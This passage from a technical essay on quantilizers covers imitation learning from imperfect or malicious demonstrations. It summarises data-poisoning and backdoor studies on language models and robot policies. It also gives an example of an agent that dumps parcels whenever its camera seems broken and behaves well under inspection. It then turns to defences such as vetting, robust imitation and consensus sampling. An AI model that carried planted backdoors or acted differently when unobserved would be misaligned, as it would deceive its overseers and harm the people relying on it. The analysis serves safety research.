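| Undercooking, if diners enjoy the juicier meat | 5% | Raises it | 50% |

If one undercooked dinner in ten makes someone ill, people make someone ill with 0.5 percent of their dinners. The quantilizer does so with 0.625 percent of its dinners if diners can't taste the difference, and with 5 percent if they prefer undercooked chicken. The 5 percent rate is ten times the human rate, which is the most the cost bound allows.

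A quantilizer can still make slips that lower the score in a long task, because flawless attempts become rare. With a 1 percent chance of a slip at each of 100 steps, 37 percent of human attempts are flawless, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which samples from the best tenth, can avoid flawed attempts entirely. With 500 steps, fewer than 1 percent are flawless, and the best tenth averages about 1.5 slips per attempt, compared with five across all human attempts.

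Shared errors are harder to remove because the demonstrations may contain few alternatives. If diners heavily penalized rinsing but 95 percent of cooks did it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still rinse half the time. If every cook did it, changing q would not remove the error.

When some demonstrators lack skill, ranking mostly favors the more skilled ones, as a designer would want, because skilled people tend to score higher. The exception is a beginner who scores well by skipping a precaution they never learned, such as checking that the chicken is cooked through.

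### Weighting demonstrations and estimating expertise

Designers can try to train a better imitator instead of relying on the proxy to remove mistakes, for example by giving better demonstrations more weight. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) weighted demonstrations by confidence scores that describe their quality. They found that scoring only a small portion of the demonstrations improved imitation significantly. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) describes a method that learns the weights by repeatedly training an imitator on the weighted demonstrations, checking the result against a partial ranking of trajectories, and adjusting the weights.

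*SARM* (2025) weights 200 hours of T-shirt folding demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a two-armed robot. It compares four policies: one trained on all the demonstrations, one trained only on the quick ones, and two trained on all of them with weights from different reward models. The argument against keeping only quick demonstrations is that this can't emphasize those that need careful judgment, such as deciding whether a shirt is flat enough to fold.

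Taking the weights from the imitator itself is risky. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) discusses a method that weights actions by the probability the imitator gives them, and warns that the weights tend to drift towards bad demonstrations when those are the majority. If 70 percent of cooks rinse their chicken, one round of this reweighting raises the imitator's rate to 84 percent, and four rounds to 99 percent.

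Another approach estimates how good each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that there is one best policy and that less expert people follow it less reliably. When there are n possible actions, a demonstrator with expertise ρ takes action a with probability:

ρ × (best policy's probability of a) + (1 − ρ)/n.

A demonstrator with expertise ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. Each recording is labeled with the demonstrator's identity but not their skill. The algorithm estimates the best policy and everyone's expertise together, by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. Someone whose actions often look random gets a low ρ and has less influence on the learned policy.

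Beliaev and colleagues tested this on robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Six people had steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod, and the collection labels two of them "worse", two "okay" and two "better". Each pair gave 100 demonstrations. Over seven combinations of these pairs, the method succeeded 66.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 percent for a standard imitator. But with all 300 demonstrations, both succeeded 78 percent of the time.

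The standard imitator also did better when trained on all six people than on only the best two, which gave a 66 percent success rate. This shows that discarding clumsy demonstrations can be a mistake, but not that they are as good as skilled ones, because the full set was three times as large. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of agents for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, reports that filtering for better games hurts generalization. Its solution is to train on all the games, then fine-tune on top-tier ones.

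The formula treats low skill as random noise, so it can't detect an error that most demonstrators share. If most cooks make the mistake of rinsing their chicken, the formula makes rinsing appear to be the best policy and a cook who knows not to rinse appear unskilled.

### Learning from rankings

People can often say which of two attempts is better even when they can't do the task well. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such comparisons to learn a reward function. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each moment of a demonstration a reward. If the rewards for demonstrations i and j add up to Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's predicted probability that j is better is:

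exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the rankings. A reinforcement learner then maximizes the learned reward.

T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations for each of eight Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, not people. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, including Breakout, where it scored 221 against the demonstration's 32. In Hero it scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. When paid workers supplied the rankings, 63 to 88 percent of their comparisons were correct, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also beat the best of several novice human players in three games out of five.

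*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) points out that rankings, unlike plain demonstrations, show what to avoid as well as what to do. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) compares methods with and without rankings on 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds. With 20 imperfect demonstrations, a method that used their ranking earned an average of 0.006 less reward than the best policy, while one that ignored the ranking earned 3.078 less.

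However, T-REX is a maximizer, so it has no cost bound. In the game Q*bert, it scored over 32,000 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. That was harmless in a game, but a quantilizer is supposed to make such discoveries rare. A quantilizer could use the learned reward as its proxy utility and still draw its candidates from human behavior.

### Selecting demonstrations by their effect

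A demonstration that looks good may not produce a good policy. As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains, an imitator learns to predict single actions, but people judge it on whether it completes the task. Researchers have therefore begun to select demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) first train a policy on all the demonstrations, then run it 25 to 100 times and record which attempts succeed. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had more weight, to calculate how much each demonstration encouraged each action in those attempts. A demonstration's score rises if it encouraged actions in successful attempts and falls if it encouraged actions in failed ones. They then retrain the policy on the highest-scoring demonstrations.

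In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After selection, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts, with 25 attempts per policy. Methods that scored the quality of demonstrations did much worse because they tended to give low scores to the pick-up demonstrations, which used the more robust strategy but varied more.

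The value of selecting demonstrations also depends on the task. On robomimic's nut-placing task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, but on a simple lifting task about 15 percent of the data was enough.

*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for curating demonstrations. Some methods pick demonstrations that resemble a few examples of the target task, which is fast but doesn't account for the policy. Others estimate each demonstration's effect on the policy, which usually requires a training run. The paper's own method, PICKER, measures how a pretrained policy's predicted actions differ from the demonstrated ones. It keeps demonstrations on which the policy errs in the same direction as on the target examples, since training on them should correct both errors.

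On three robomimic tasks, 76 percent of the demonstrations that PICKER chose were labeled "better", compared with 30 percent of a random selection, even though PICKER never used the labels. The resulting policies succeeded 58.2 percent of the time, against 40.9 percent for random selection. A method based on visual similarity did almost as well, at 57.3 percent.

The gains were smaller when the demonstrations came from other tasks. On one such benchmark, the success rate was 30.9 percent with random selection, 35.3 percent with PICKER, and 29.8, 30.8 and 33.4 percent with three methods that estimate effects by training. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the training-based methods with different random seeds, only 40 to 55 percent of the selections overlapped. So curation seems to separate skilled from unskilled attempts at the same task well, but it is not yet dependable in general.

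None of these experiments tests for hidden costs. Selecting demonstrations by task success does nothing to remove a harm that doesn't affect success.

### Cleaning data uses up the safety margin

Like a quantilizer, all of these methods use an imperfect score to favor some human behavior over the rest. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* presents filtering followed by imitation as a way to improve a policy. For language models, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the reward-weighted regression framework to link imitation with reinforcement learning.

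Keeping only a fraction p of the demonstrations has the same cost as narrowing the group of demonstrators: an action can become up to 1/p times as likely. If the imitator reproduces the remaining demonstrations perfectly, then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / (p × q), where D is the distribution before cleaning.

Keeping the best tenth of demonstrations and then quantilizing at q = 0.1 can therefore multiply the human rate of harm by up to 100. If both steps use the same score, the result is a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the dinner example, suppose diners prefer undercooked chicken and the designers keep the best-rated tenth of dinners. Half of the dinners they keep are undercooked, and the quantilizer then undercooks every dinner. Its dinners cause illness 10 percent of the time, which is 20 times the human rate and twice the maximum that q = 0.1 alone would allow.

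Weighting demonstrations can also make an action more likely, by at most a factor of the highest weight divided by the average weight. For example, if the weights are between 0 and 1 and average 0.25, an action can become up to four times as likely.

These factors are substantial in practice. On the benchmark where random selection succeeded 30.9 percent of the time, Jeong and colleagues kept 450 of 4,500 available demonstrations, which allows a factor of ten before any quantilizing. People also filter demonstrations without thinking of it as cleaning. Agia and colleagues, for example, define their training data as demonstrations that completed the task. If operators succeed half the time, deleting the failures already makes p 0.5.

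Measuring harm again in the cleaned data does not recover the margin for harms that have never occurred. If 10,000 demonstrations contain no serious accident, designers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 3 percent. If they keep only 1,000 demonstrations and measure again, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and multiplying by ten gives the same 3 percent bound.

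Cleaning the demonstrations does help with harms that people can recognize. If 100 of the original 10,000 demonstrations had caused an accident, the bound before cleaning would be 100 percent. If a random sample of 1,000 from a much larger cleaned set contained no accidents, the bound would fall to 3 percent. Reviewers who check for harm are therefore more useful than a filter that selects for high performance, though neither removes harms that nobody can see. Deliberately harmful demonstrations are even harder to remove, because the people who made them may try to get past the filter.

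### Can an imitator be better than the people it imitates?

*Transcendence*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), proves that an imitator can't beat the best of its demonstrators if it reproduces their combined behavior exactly and all of them contribute equally in every situation. Its average reward is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best.

An imitator can make fewer mistakes than its demonstrators if it samples at a low temperature, a setting that controls how closely its choices follow the probabilities it has learned. At a temperature of 1, it chooses actions with exactly those probabilities, and near zero it almost always chooses the most probable action. Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote, in which no single mistake gets many votes if people make different ones.

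Zhang and colleagues trained models on online chess games. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when sampled at very low temperature. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data, probably because stronger players' moves were less varied. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

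In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts. Each expert was right about 20 percent of the facts, but their errors were independent. At low temperature, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, while at a temperature of 1 it stayed close to the experts' accuracy. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, which choosing the most common answer doesn't remove. A model may still do well if people mostly write about what they know, since most of the text on each subject then comes from people who understand it.

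Beliaev and colleagues obtained a similar result by estimating each demonstrator's expertise. They simulated three demonstrators, each of whom was an expert at one of three tasks and almost always acted at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

Voting is also a form of selection, but by popularity instead of proxy utility. In the dinner example, a vote on each choice eliminates undercooking, which happens in only 5 percent of dinners, but makes rinsing universal. An action that people take with probability m becomes up to 1/m times as likely, so rinsing becomes about 1.4 times as likely. A vote also leaves a quantilizer with almost nothing to choose from, so a designer who wants variety has to keep the temperature higher.

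Actions chosen by vote are individually typical of humans, but a long sequence of them may not be. In a chess game played by vote, each move is the one people would most often make, but the increases in probability multiply across moves, as they do when a quantilizer selects at every step. If a human player would have a 50 percent chance of making each of 40 moves, the vote makes the whole sequence about a trillion times as likely. The game is human in style, but no player in the data is that consistent. For tasks where mistakes cause most of the harm, this consistency is an improvement, and designers may reasonably accept it.

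An imitator that combines different people's knowledge departs further from its demonstrators than one that only removes their errors. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model might work out where a company's founder was born, even if no single expert could, because one expert knows who the founder is and another knows where that person was born. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. But if an imitator combines knowledge this way, it may propose plans that no single demonstrator knew enough to carry out, and the harm those plans would do can't be judged from the demonstrators' accident records.

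## What happens when some demonstrators mean harm?

A malicious demonstrator is more dangerous to a quantilizer than a careless one, because a malicious demonstrator can look for harmful actions that score well. A very small number of malicious demonstrators can control most of what the quantilizer does.

Suppose a share e of the demonstrations is malicious and the rest are honest. The base distribution is then a mixture:

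D(a) = (1 − e) × H(a) + e × M(a),

where H is the distribution of honest demonstrators' actions and M is that of malicious ones. A perfect imitator reproduces this mixture. Quantilizing makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so the malicious demonstrations, which supply e of the base probability, can supply at most e/q of the quantilizer's choices.

Malicious demonstrators reach that limit if every malicious action outscores every honest one. The quantilizer goes down the ranked list, first taking all the malicious probability, e, then filling the remaining q − e with honest actions. If e is at least q, it includes no honest actions.

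If one demonstration in 1,000 is malicious (e = 0.1 percent), up to a tenth of the quantilizer's choices are malicious at q = 1 percent, and all of them can be at q = 0.1 percent. A designer who wants to keep the malicious share to at most 1 percent in the worst case needs a q of at least 10 percent.

Best-of-N sampling does slightly better, because the draws sometimes include no malicious action. With 1,000 draws, the best one is malicious up to 63 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the quantilizer with q = 0.1 percent.

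The cost bound still holds, but it is a multiple of the average hidden cost of the demonstrations, which malicious demonstrations raise. If 0.1 percent of demonstrated actions are malicious and each costs $1 million, they add $1,000 to the average cost of a task. At q = 1 percent, the bound is 100 times the average, so it rises by $100,000.

### Harm that scores well

Like any other harm, malicious behavior becomes more common under a quantilizer only if it tends to score well. The table shows its share of the quantilizer's choices when e = 0.1 percent.

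| How malicious actions score | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below the cutoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Just like honest actions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half make the top fraction | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| All above honest actions | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Suppose an agent writes software, and the proxy is how many automated tests the program passes. A contractor who deletes files out of spite fails the tests, so the quantilizer never copies that contractor. Another contractor writes excellent code with a hidden security flaw. The code passes every test, so a smaller q makes the quantilizer more likely to choose it.

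Harmful demonstrations can score well on the proxy even if nobody plans to attack the quantilizer. A fraudulent trader wants money, and a trading agent's proxy measures money, so successful fraud scores well. Someone who does plan an attack can aim for a high score if they know the proxy. Even if designers keep it secret, proxies like "passes the tests" and "makes a profit" are not hard to guess.

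### How common is deliberate harm?

Deliberate plane crashes are one of the few kinds of intentional harm that investigators count carefully. According to *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of depression and suicide among airline pilots, 24 of the 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012 (0.33 percent) were pilot suicides.

In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps. The review *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* compares US accidents before and after that crash. Suicides made up six of 1,292 fatal accidents in the previous five years (0.46 percent) and three of 454 in the next two (0.66 percent). At the earlier rate, about two of the 454 would have been suicides, so one extra case is weak evidence of an increase.

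The rate may not be constant, however. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a fatal accident was 3.68 times as likely to be a suicide as before. By the third year the ratio was close to 1. The first-year figure was statistically significant but is based on four cases.

These are shares of fatal accidents, not of flights, so none of them can serve as e. The 24 cases average 1.2 a year. If we assume, for illustration, that pilots make ten million flights a year, e would be about one in eight million. With q = 1 percent, the bound would be about one in 83,000. But a quantilizer that scored flights by safe arrival would never choose a deliberate crash, however small its q.

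Pilot suicides are also weak evidence of how many people would hurt others for gain. Only one passenger died in the nine cases before and after the Germanwings crash. And investigators have to judge what a dead pilot intended, so they may classify some suicides as accidents.

Fraud and sabotage by employees are closer to the quantilizer's worst case, but they are much harder to count because successful fraud leaves no obvious evidence. Recorded rates are therefore minimums. Designers can remove the fraudsters they know about, but those who hide their fraud best will remain in the data.

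Where anyone may contribute demonstrations, crime and accident statistics don't limit e at all. One determined person could supply thousands of them.

### Demonstrators who behave well only while recorded

Some people behave well only when they know someone is watching. This can help a quantilizer, because an imitator learns from what people did while being recorded, not from what they would have liked to do.

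Suppose an agent delivers parcels, and the proxy is how many it marks as delivered each hour. Drivers who think nobody is watching dump the parcels and mark them as delivered on one trip in 100. If every recording comes from a van with a camera that the driver knows about, the demonstrations contain no dumping, and a quantilizer built on them may dump parcels less often than the drivers do.

A problem arises if 1 percent of the recordings come from vans whose cameras seemed broken. An imitator that can tell these recordings apart learns that drivers dump parcels on 1 percent of such trips. With q = 1 percent, the quantilizer then dumps its parcels every time its own camera seems broken, and delivers them properly whenever an inspector is watching.

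One remedy is to remove from the imitator's input anything that indicates whether someone is watching. Dumping then makes up only one in 10,000 of all recorded trips, so the quantilizer does it at most 1 percent of the time. That rate is better, but the dumping now also happens on camera, where designers can at least notice it.

A good record is also weak evidence about a person's later contributions, because a patient attacker can supply honest demonstrations for a year to earn a designer's trust.

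### How little bad data is enough?

Adding harmful examples to a model's training data is called data poisoning. Many studies of it concern backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training text. In later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the data.

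This is consistent with the mixture calculation, because e is the malicious share of demonstrations in the situation the quantilizer faces. If e were 0.00016 percent there, as it is across the whole dataset, then with q = 0.1 percent malicious demonstrations would supply at most 0.16 percent of the quantilizer's choices. But if only the attacker's examples contain the cue, e is 100 percent whenever the cue appears. Every candidate is then malicious, and even plain imitation is unsafe.

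Smaller experiments on imitators that control movement had similar results. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained imitators to drive in a simple racing game. Poisoning 2.3 percent of the data gave an attacker nearly complete control over one of the car's actions whenever the cue appeared. Without the cue, the poisoned imitator averaged 839 points, compared with 841 for a clean one.

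The timing of the cue also mattered. One poisoned imitator's average score fell from 833 to 795 when the cue appeared at random moments, and to below −4,700 when it appeared equally often but at critical moments.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested a model on a real robot arm that had to pick up a toy brick and put it on a target. The unpoisoned model succeeded about half the time without the cue, but only 27.8 percent of the time with it. One bad demonstration cut success with the cue to 6.7 percent, and adding three to 320 good ones cut it to zero. Without the cue, the model trained on three bad demonstrations still succeeded about half the time.

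Poisoning can also work without a cue. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added training text that favored one company over a rival. Without this text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company 52.5 percent of the time. This rose to 63.7 percent when the slanted text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, and to 71.5 percent at 0.1 percent. The slanted text was probably a large share of the training text that compared the two companies, which would explain why so little of it had an effect. Further training on clean instructions removed most of the effect, leaving the preference two or three percentage points above that of a clean model.

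Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to expose any of this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use the same mixture to study average quality on clean text. They prove that under smooth conditions, the damage grows with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth as much poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, the damage followed a different power of the share, which changed with model size and training time. A backdoor that needs only 250 documents can work at a share far too small to lower average quality noticeably.

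The same problem appears in medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a training dataset with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

The language-model results carry over only in part to a human-anchored quantilizer. They apply most directly to one built on a language model, which inherits any backdoors the model has. For imitators of physical actions, Bühler and Schutera tested one task on one robot, and they leave open whether a handful of bad demonstrations would still be enough to plant a backdoor in a much larger dataset. For an everyday situation with millions of honest demonstrations, the mixture calculation is a better guide than the figure of 250 to whether bad demonstrations can take over, and the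 danger comes from a small q.

### Imitation that tolerates bad data

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker can alter fewer than half of the recorded actions, in any way. The method splits the data at random into small batches, compares two candidate imitators on each batch, and uses the median result. If 10 percent of the actions are corrupt, each batch holds at most three actions. At least two-thirds of the batches are then clean, so the corrupt ones can't move the median far.

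In four simulated robot tasks with up to 20 percent corruption, this method did nearly as well as behavior cloning on clean data, while ordinary behavior cloning on the corrupted data failed badly. But the corrupt actions were random or extreme movements, and the demonstrations came from a trained program. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) similarly tests with noisy sensors, noisy actions, scrambled recordings and reversed rewards. Noise and scrambling rarely produce a high-scoring plan, so these tests are closer to the case of the spiteful contractor than to that of the clever one.

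The guarantee is also too weak for a small q. It concerns total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Even with unlimited data, the average squared distance between the imitator and the honest expert may be on the order of the corrupted share. If that share is 0.1 percent, the distance may be about 3 percent, ignoring an unknown constant. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent could draw all its actions from the 3 percent of the imitator's probability that differs from the expert's.

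The method assumes that all honest demonstrators follow one expert policy. In real groups, some honest people do unusual things, and the rarity of an action isn't enough to distinguish them from malicious demonstrators.

*COPA* (2022) deals with agents that learn from recorded trajectories and rewards. It divides the trajectories into separate parts, trains a policy on each part, and lets the policies vote. Each trajectory belongs to only one part, so adding a bad one can change at most one vote. If 70 policies out of 100 vote for one action and 30 for another, an attacker needs at least 20 bad trajectories to produce a tie. An attacker who contributes to every part can change every vote, so designers should put all of one person's demonstrations in the same part.

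### Vetting and tracing contributors

Vetting lowers e directly. Suppose a background check rejects 90 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest ones. A malicious share of one in 1,000 then falls to about one in 9,500, so the designer can use a q almost ten times smaller with the same worst-case share. But the malicious people who pass may be unusually good at hiding their intent.

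Checks at hiring can also miss warnings that come later. In the nine pilot suicides before and after the Germanwings crash, six of the pilots had told someone they intended to kill themselves.

Designers can also limit how much data each person contributes. With 1,000 equal contributors, a single malicious one supplies 0.1 percent of the data, enough to control every choice made by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 percent. Limiting that person to 1 percent of its choices would take 100,000 equal contributors in every kind of situation the agent faces. The limit also fails if one person can register under many names.

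If designers know who supplied each demonstration, they can remove everything a malicious person contributed and retrain the imitator. This helps after someone discovers the harm, but it can't prevent the first instance of it.

Checking content helps when reviewers know what to look for. Alber and colleagues tested a filter that compared a model's answers with a database of medical knowledge. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a filter would not catch a new kind of fraud, because it relies on known facts.

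### Requiring several sources to agree

Inspecting a model's output can't reliably reveal some harms, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a flaw planted in long code. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares the probabilities that several models give to an output instead.

Their method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it:

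1. picks a model at random and draws an output from it;
2. asks all k models how likely they were to produce that output;
3. accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest answers divided by the average of all k.

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three firms each train an imitator on their own traders, and firm C's traders are mostly fraudsters. The table shows the result with s = 2.

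| Plan | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cautious trade | 0.3999 | 0.4997 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fraud | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |

Picking a firm at random and copying it leads to fraud 30 percent of the time. With consensus sampling, the chance of fraud in any one round is 0.0002, the average of the two smallest probabilities, no matter how strongly firm C favors fraud.

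In each round, the chance of producing a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Summed over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With ten rounds, the bound on fraud is 0.2 percent. The actual chance is about 0.04 percent, because the sampler usually accepts something in the first two rounds.

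The safety guarantee holds however much the models disagree, but disagreement makes the method abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between safe models by taking the smallest probability that any of them gives each output, then adding these up over all outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This bound is 12 percent for 20 rounds and 0.5 percent for 50, but the extra rounds also raise the limit on risk from 20 times to 50 times that of the safe models.

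One experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, though, the true failure rate could be as high as 12 percent, and the source that hid the numbers was deliberately simple.

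A quantilizer could draw its candidates by consensus sampling and keep drawing instead of abstaining. The multiplier on the safe models' risk is then at most 1 divided by the chance of accepting something in a round. In the trading example, this bound is 2 and about 0.04 percent of the candidates are fraudulent. With q = 1 percent, the quantilizer therefore commits fraud at most 4 percent of the time, whereas without consensus sampling it could do so every time.

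*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns a stored candidate when it would otherwise abstain. The proof above doesn't cover that candidate, because the sampler has already rejected it.

Consensus sampling depends on its sources being independent. If one trader in 1,000 is a fraudster at each of the three firms, all three imitators learn the same small share of fraud, and the sampler passes it on. Similarly, language models trained on the same web pages may share a backdoor. An attacker has to corrupt more than k − s of the models, which is much easier when they are all trained on the same data than when each has its own vetted contributors.

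Consensus sampling also discards plans that only one source would propose. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the one brilliant source might also be the malicious one, but a quantilizer often gets its best results from unusual plans. The overlap between sources can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer, since two honest people rarely write the same page. Consensus sampling therefore suits a quantilizer that chooses from a short list of trades much better than one that writes a business plan.

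## How closely must a learned imitator match people?

Even when every demonstrator is honest and skilled, a quantilizer samples from a learned imitator rather than from the demonstrators. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the imitator's average harm, whatever the demonstrators' average was. The human accident record helps bound that harm only if the imitator's distribution is close to the demonstrators'.

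One measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the imitator's and people's probabilities of the same event. If people brake at a junction 90 percent of the time and the imitator brakes there 85 percent of the time, the distance is at least 0.05.

### Correcting the cost bound

Suppose hidden cost always lies between zero and some maximum, Cmax. People's average cost is k, and the total variation distance between people and the imitator is d. Turning the human distribution into the imitator's means moving a total probability of d from some actions to others. At worst, all of it moves from harmless actions to the most harmful one, so:

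imitator's expected cost ≤ k + d × Cmax.

Applying the cost bound to the imitator gives:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (k + d × Cmax) / q.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) applies the same inequality to rewards. If each of H steps earns between 0 and 1, the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most H times the distance between their distributions over whole trajectories.

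The table assumes that people cause a catastrophe in one task in 10 million, that a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, and that q = 0.01.

| Distance between people and imitator | Ceiling on the quantilizer's catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | About 1 in 10 |
| 0.01 | No guarantee |

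At a distance of d = 0.001, almost the whole ceiling comes from the imitator's errors, so choosing safer demonstrators would barely lower it. Raising q all the way to 1, which is plain imitation, only lowers the ceiling to about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times the human rate. To keep the imitator's errors from more than doubling the ceiling, d must be no larger than k/Cmax, which here is 1 in 10 million.

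As with malicious demonstrations, the worst case is when the harmful actions outscore everything else. If the imitator produces such an action one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it one time in ten, even if no person would ever take it. Typing mistakes that ruin the plan score badly, so the quantilizer discards them.

For low-stakes work, such as the emails on which an employee's errors cost two cents on average, a distance of 0.001 may be enough. If the worst possible email costs $100 and q = 0.1, that distance raises the ceiling on expected cost from 20 cents to $1.20 per email. Capping the size of an agent's trades also helps, because it lowers Cmax.

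### Why average accuracy says little about rare harms

Engineers usually train an imitator to give high probability to the actions in the demonstrations. The standard penalty, log-loss, is the average of −log I(a) over demonstrated actions, where I(a) is the imitator's probability of action a. With unlimited data, minimizing log-loss also minimizes the KL divergence of the human distribution from the imitator's, which is the average of log(H(a)/I(a)) over the actions people take, where H(a) is the human probability of action a.

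The direction of the divergence matters here, as it did for the driving penalties. The divergence is infinite if an imitator gives zero probability to something people do one time in 1,000. If the imitator instead gives a probability of one in 1,000 to something people never do, and is otherwise perfect, the divergence is only 0.001, because the imitator has slightly less probability left for the things people do.

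The log-loss is the same whether the invented action is a misspelling or a mass killing. Two imitators could therefore have identical test scores even though one is far more dangerous than the other.

An imitator that invents harmful actions can invalidate a quantilizer's guarantee, which is a more serious error than missing good human ideas and losing some performance. The reverse divergence, which averages over the imitator's actions, would heavily penalize these invented actions. But behavior cloning can't easily minimize it, because the demonstrations don't show how likely a person would be to take each action the imitator proposes.

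Even if a person and an optimizer both have small divergences from an imitator, the optimizer's divergence from the person can be large. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves this with an action that a trusted person never takes. Suppose the imitator and the optimizer both take it with probability ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. The optimizer's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is less than ε, but the optimizer's divergence from the person is infinite. An engineer who trains an imitator to cover what people do, then keeps an optimizer close to it, may still get an optimizer that does things no person would.

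Total variation distances do chain, since the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. However, the same paper shows that total variation is a poor limit on an optimizer. An optimizer allowed to move a fixed amount of probability moves it all to the actions with the highest expected score, even if the imitator is perfect.

A limit on ratios would protect the cost bound better. If the imitator makes no action more than r times as likely as people do, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most r × k/q, with no Cmax term. With r = 2, the bound in the example is 1 in 50,000. But verifying such a ratio for 1-in-10-million events takes an enormous amount of data.

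Designers could instead directly measure how often the imitator proposes harmful actions by checking a sample of its proposals. As with human records, confirming a rate below one in 10 million takes about 30 million cases, all harmless. A computer can generate that many proposals, but somebody has to judge what each would do if carried out.

### How errors accumulate

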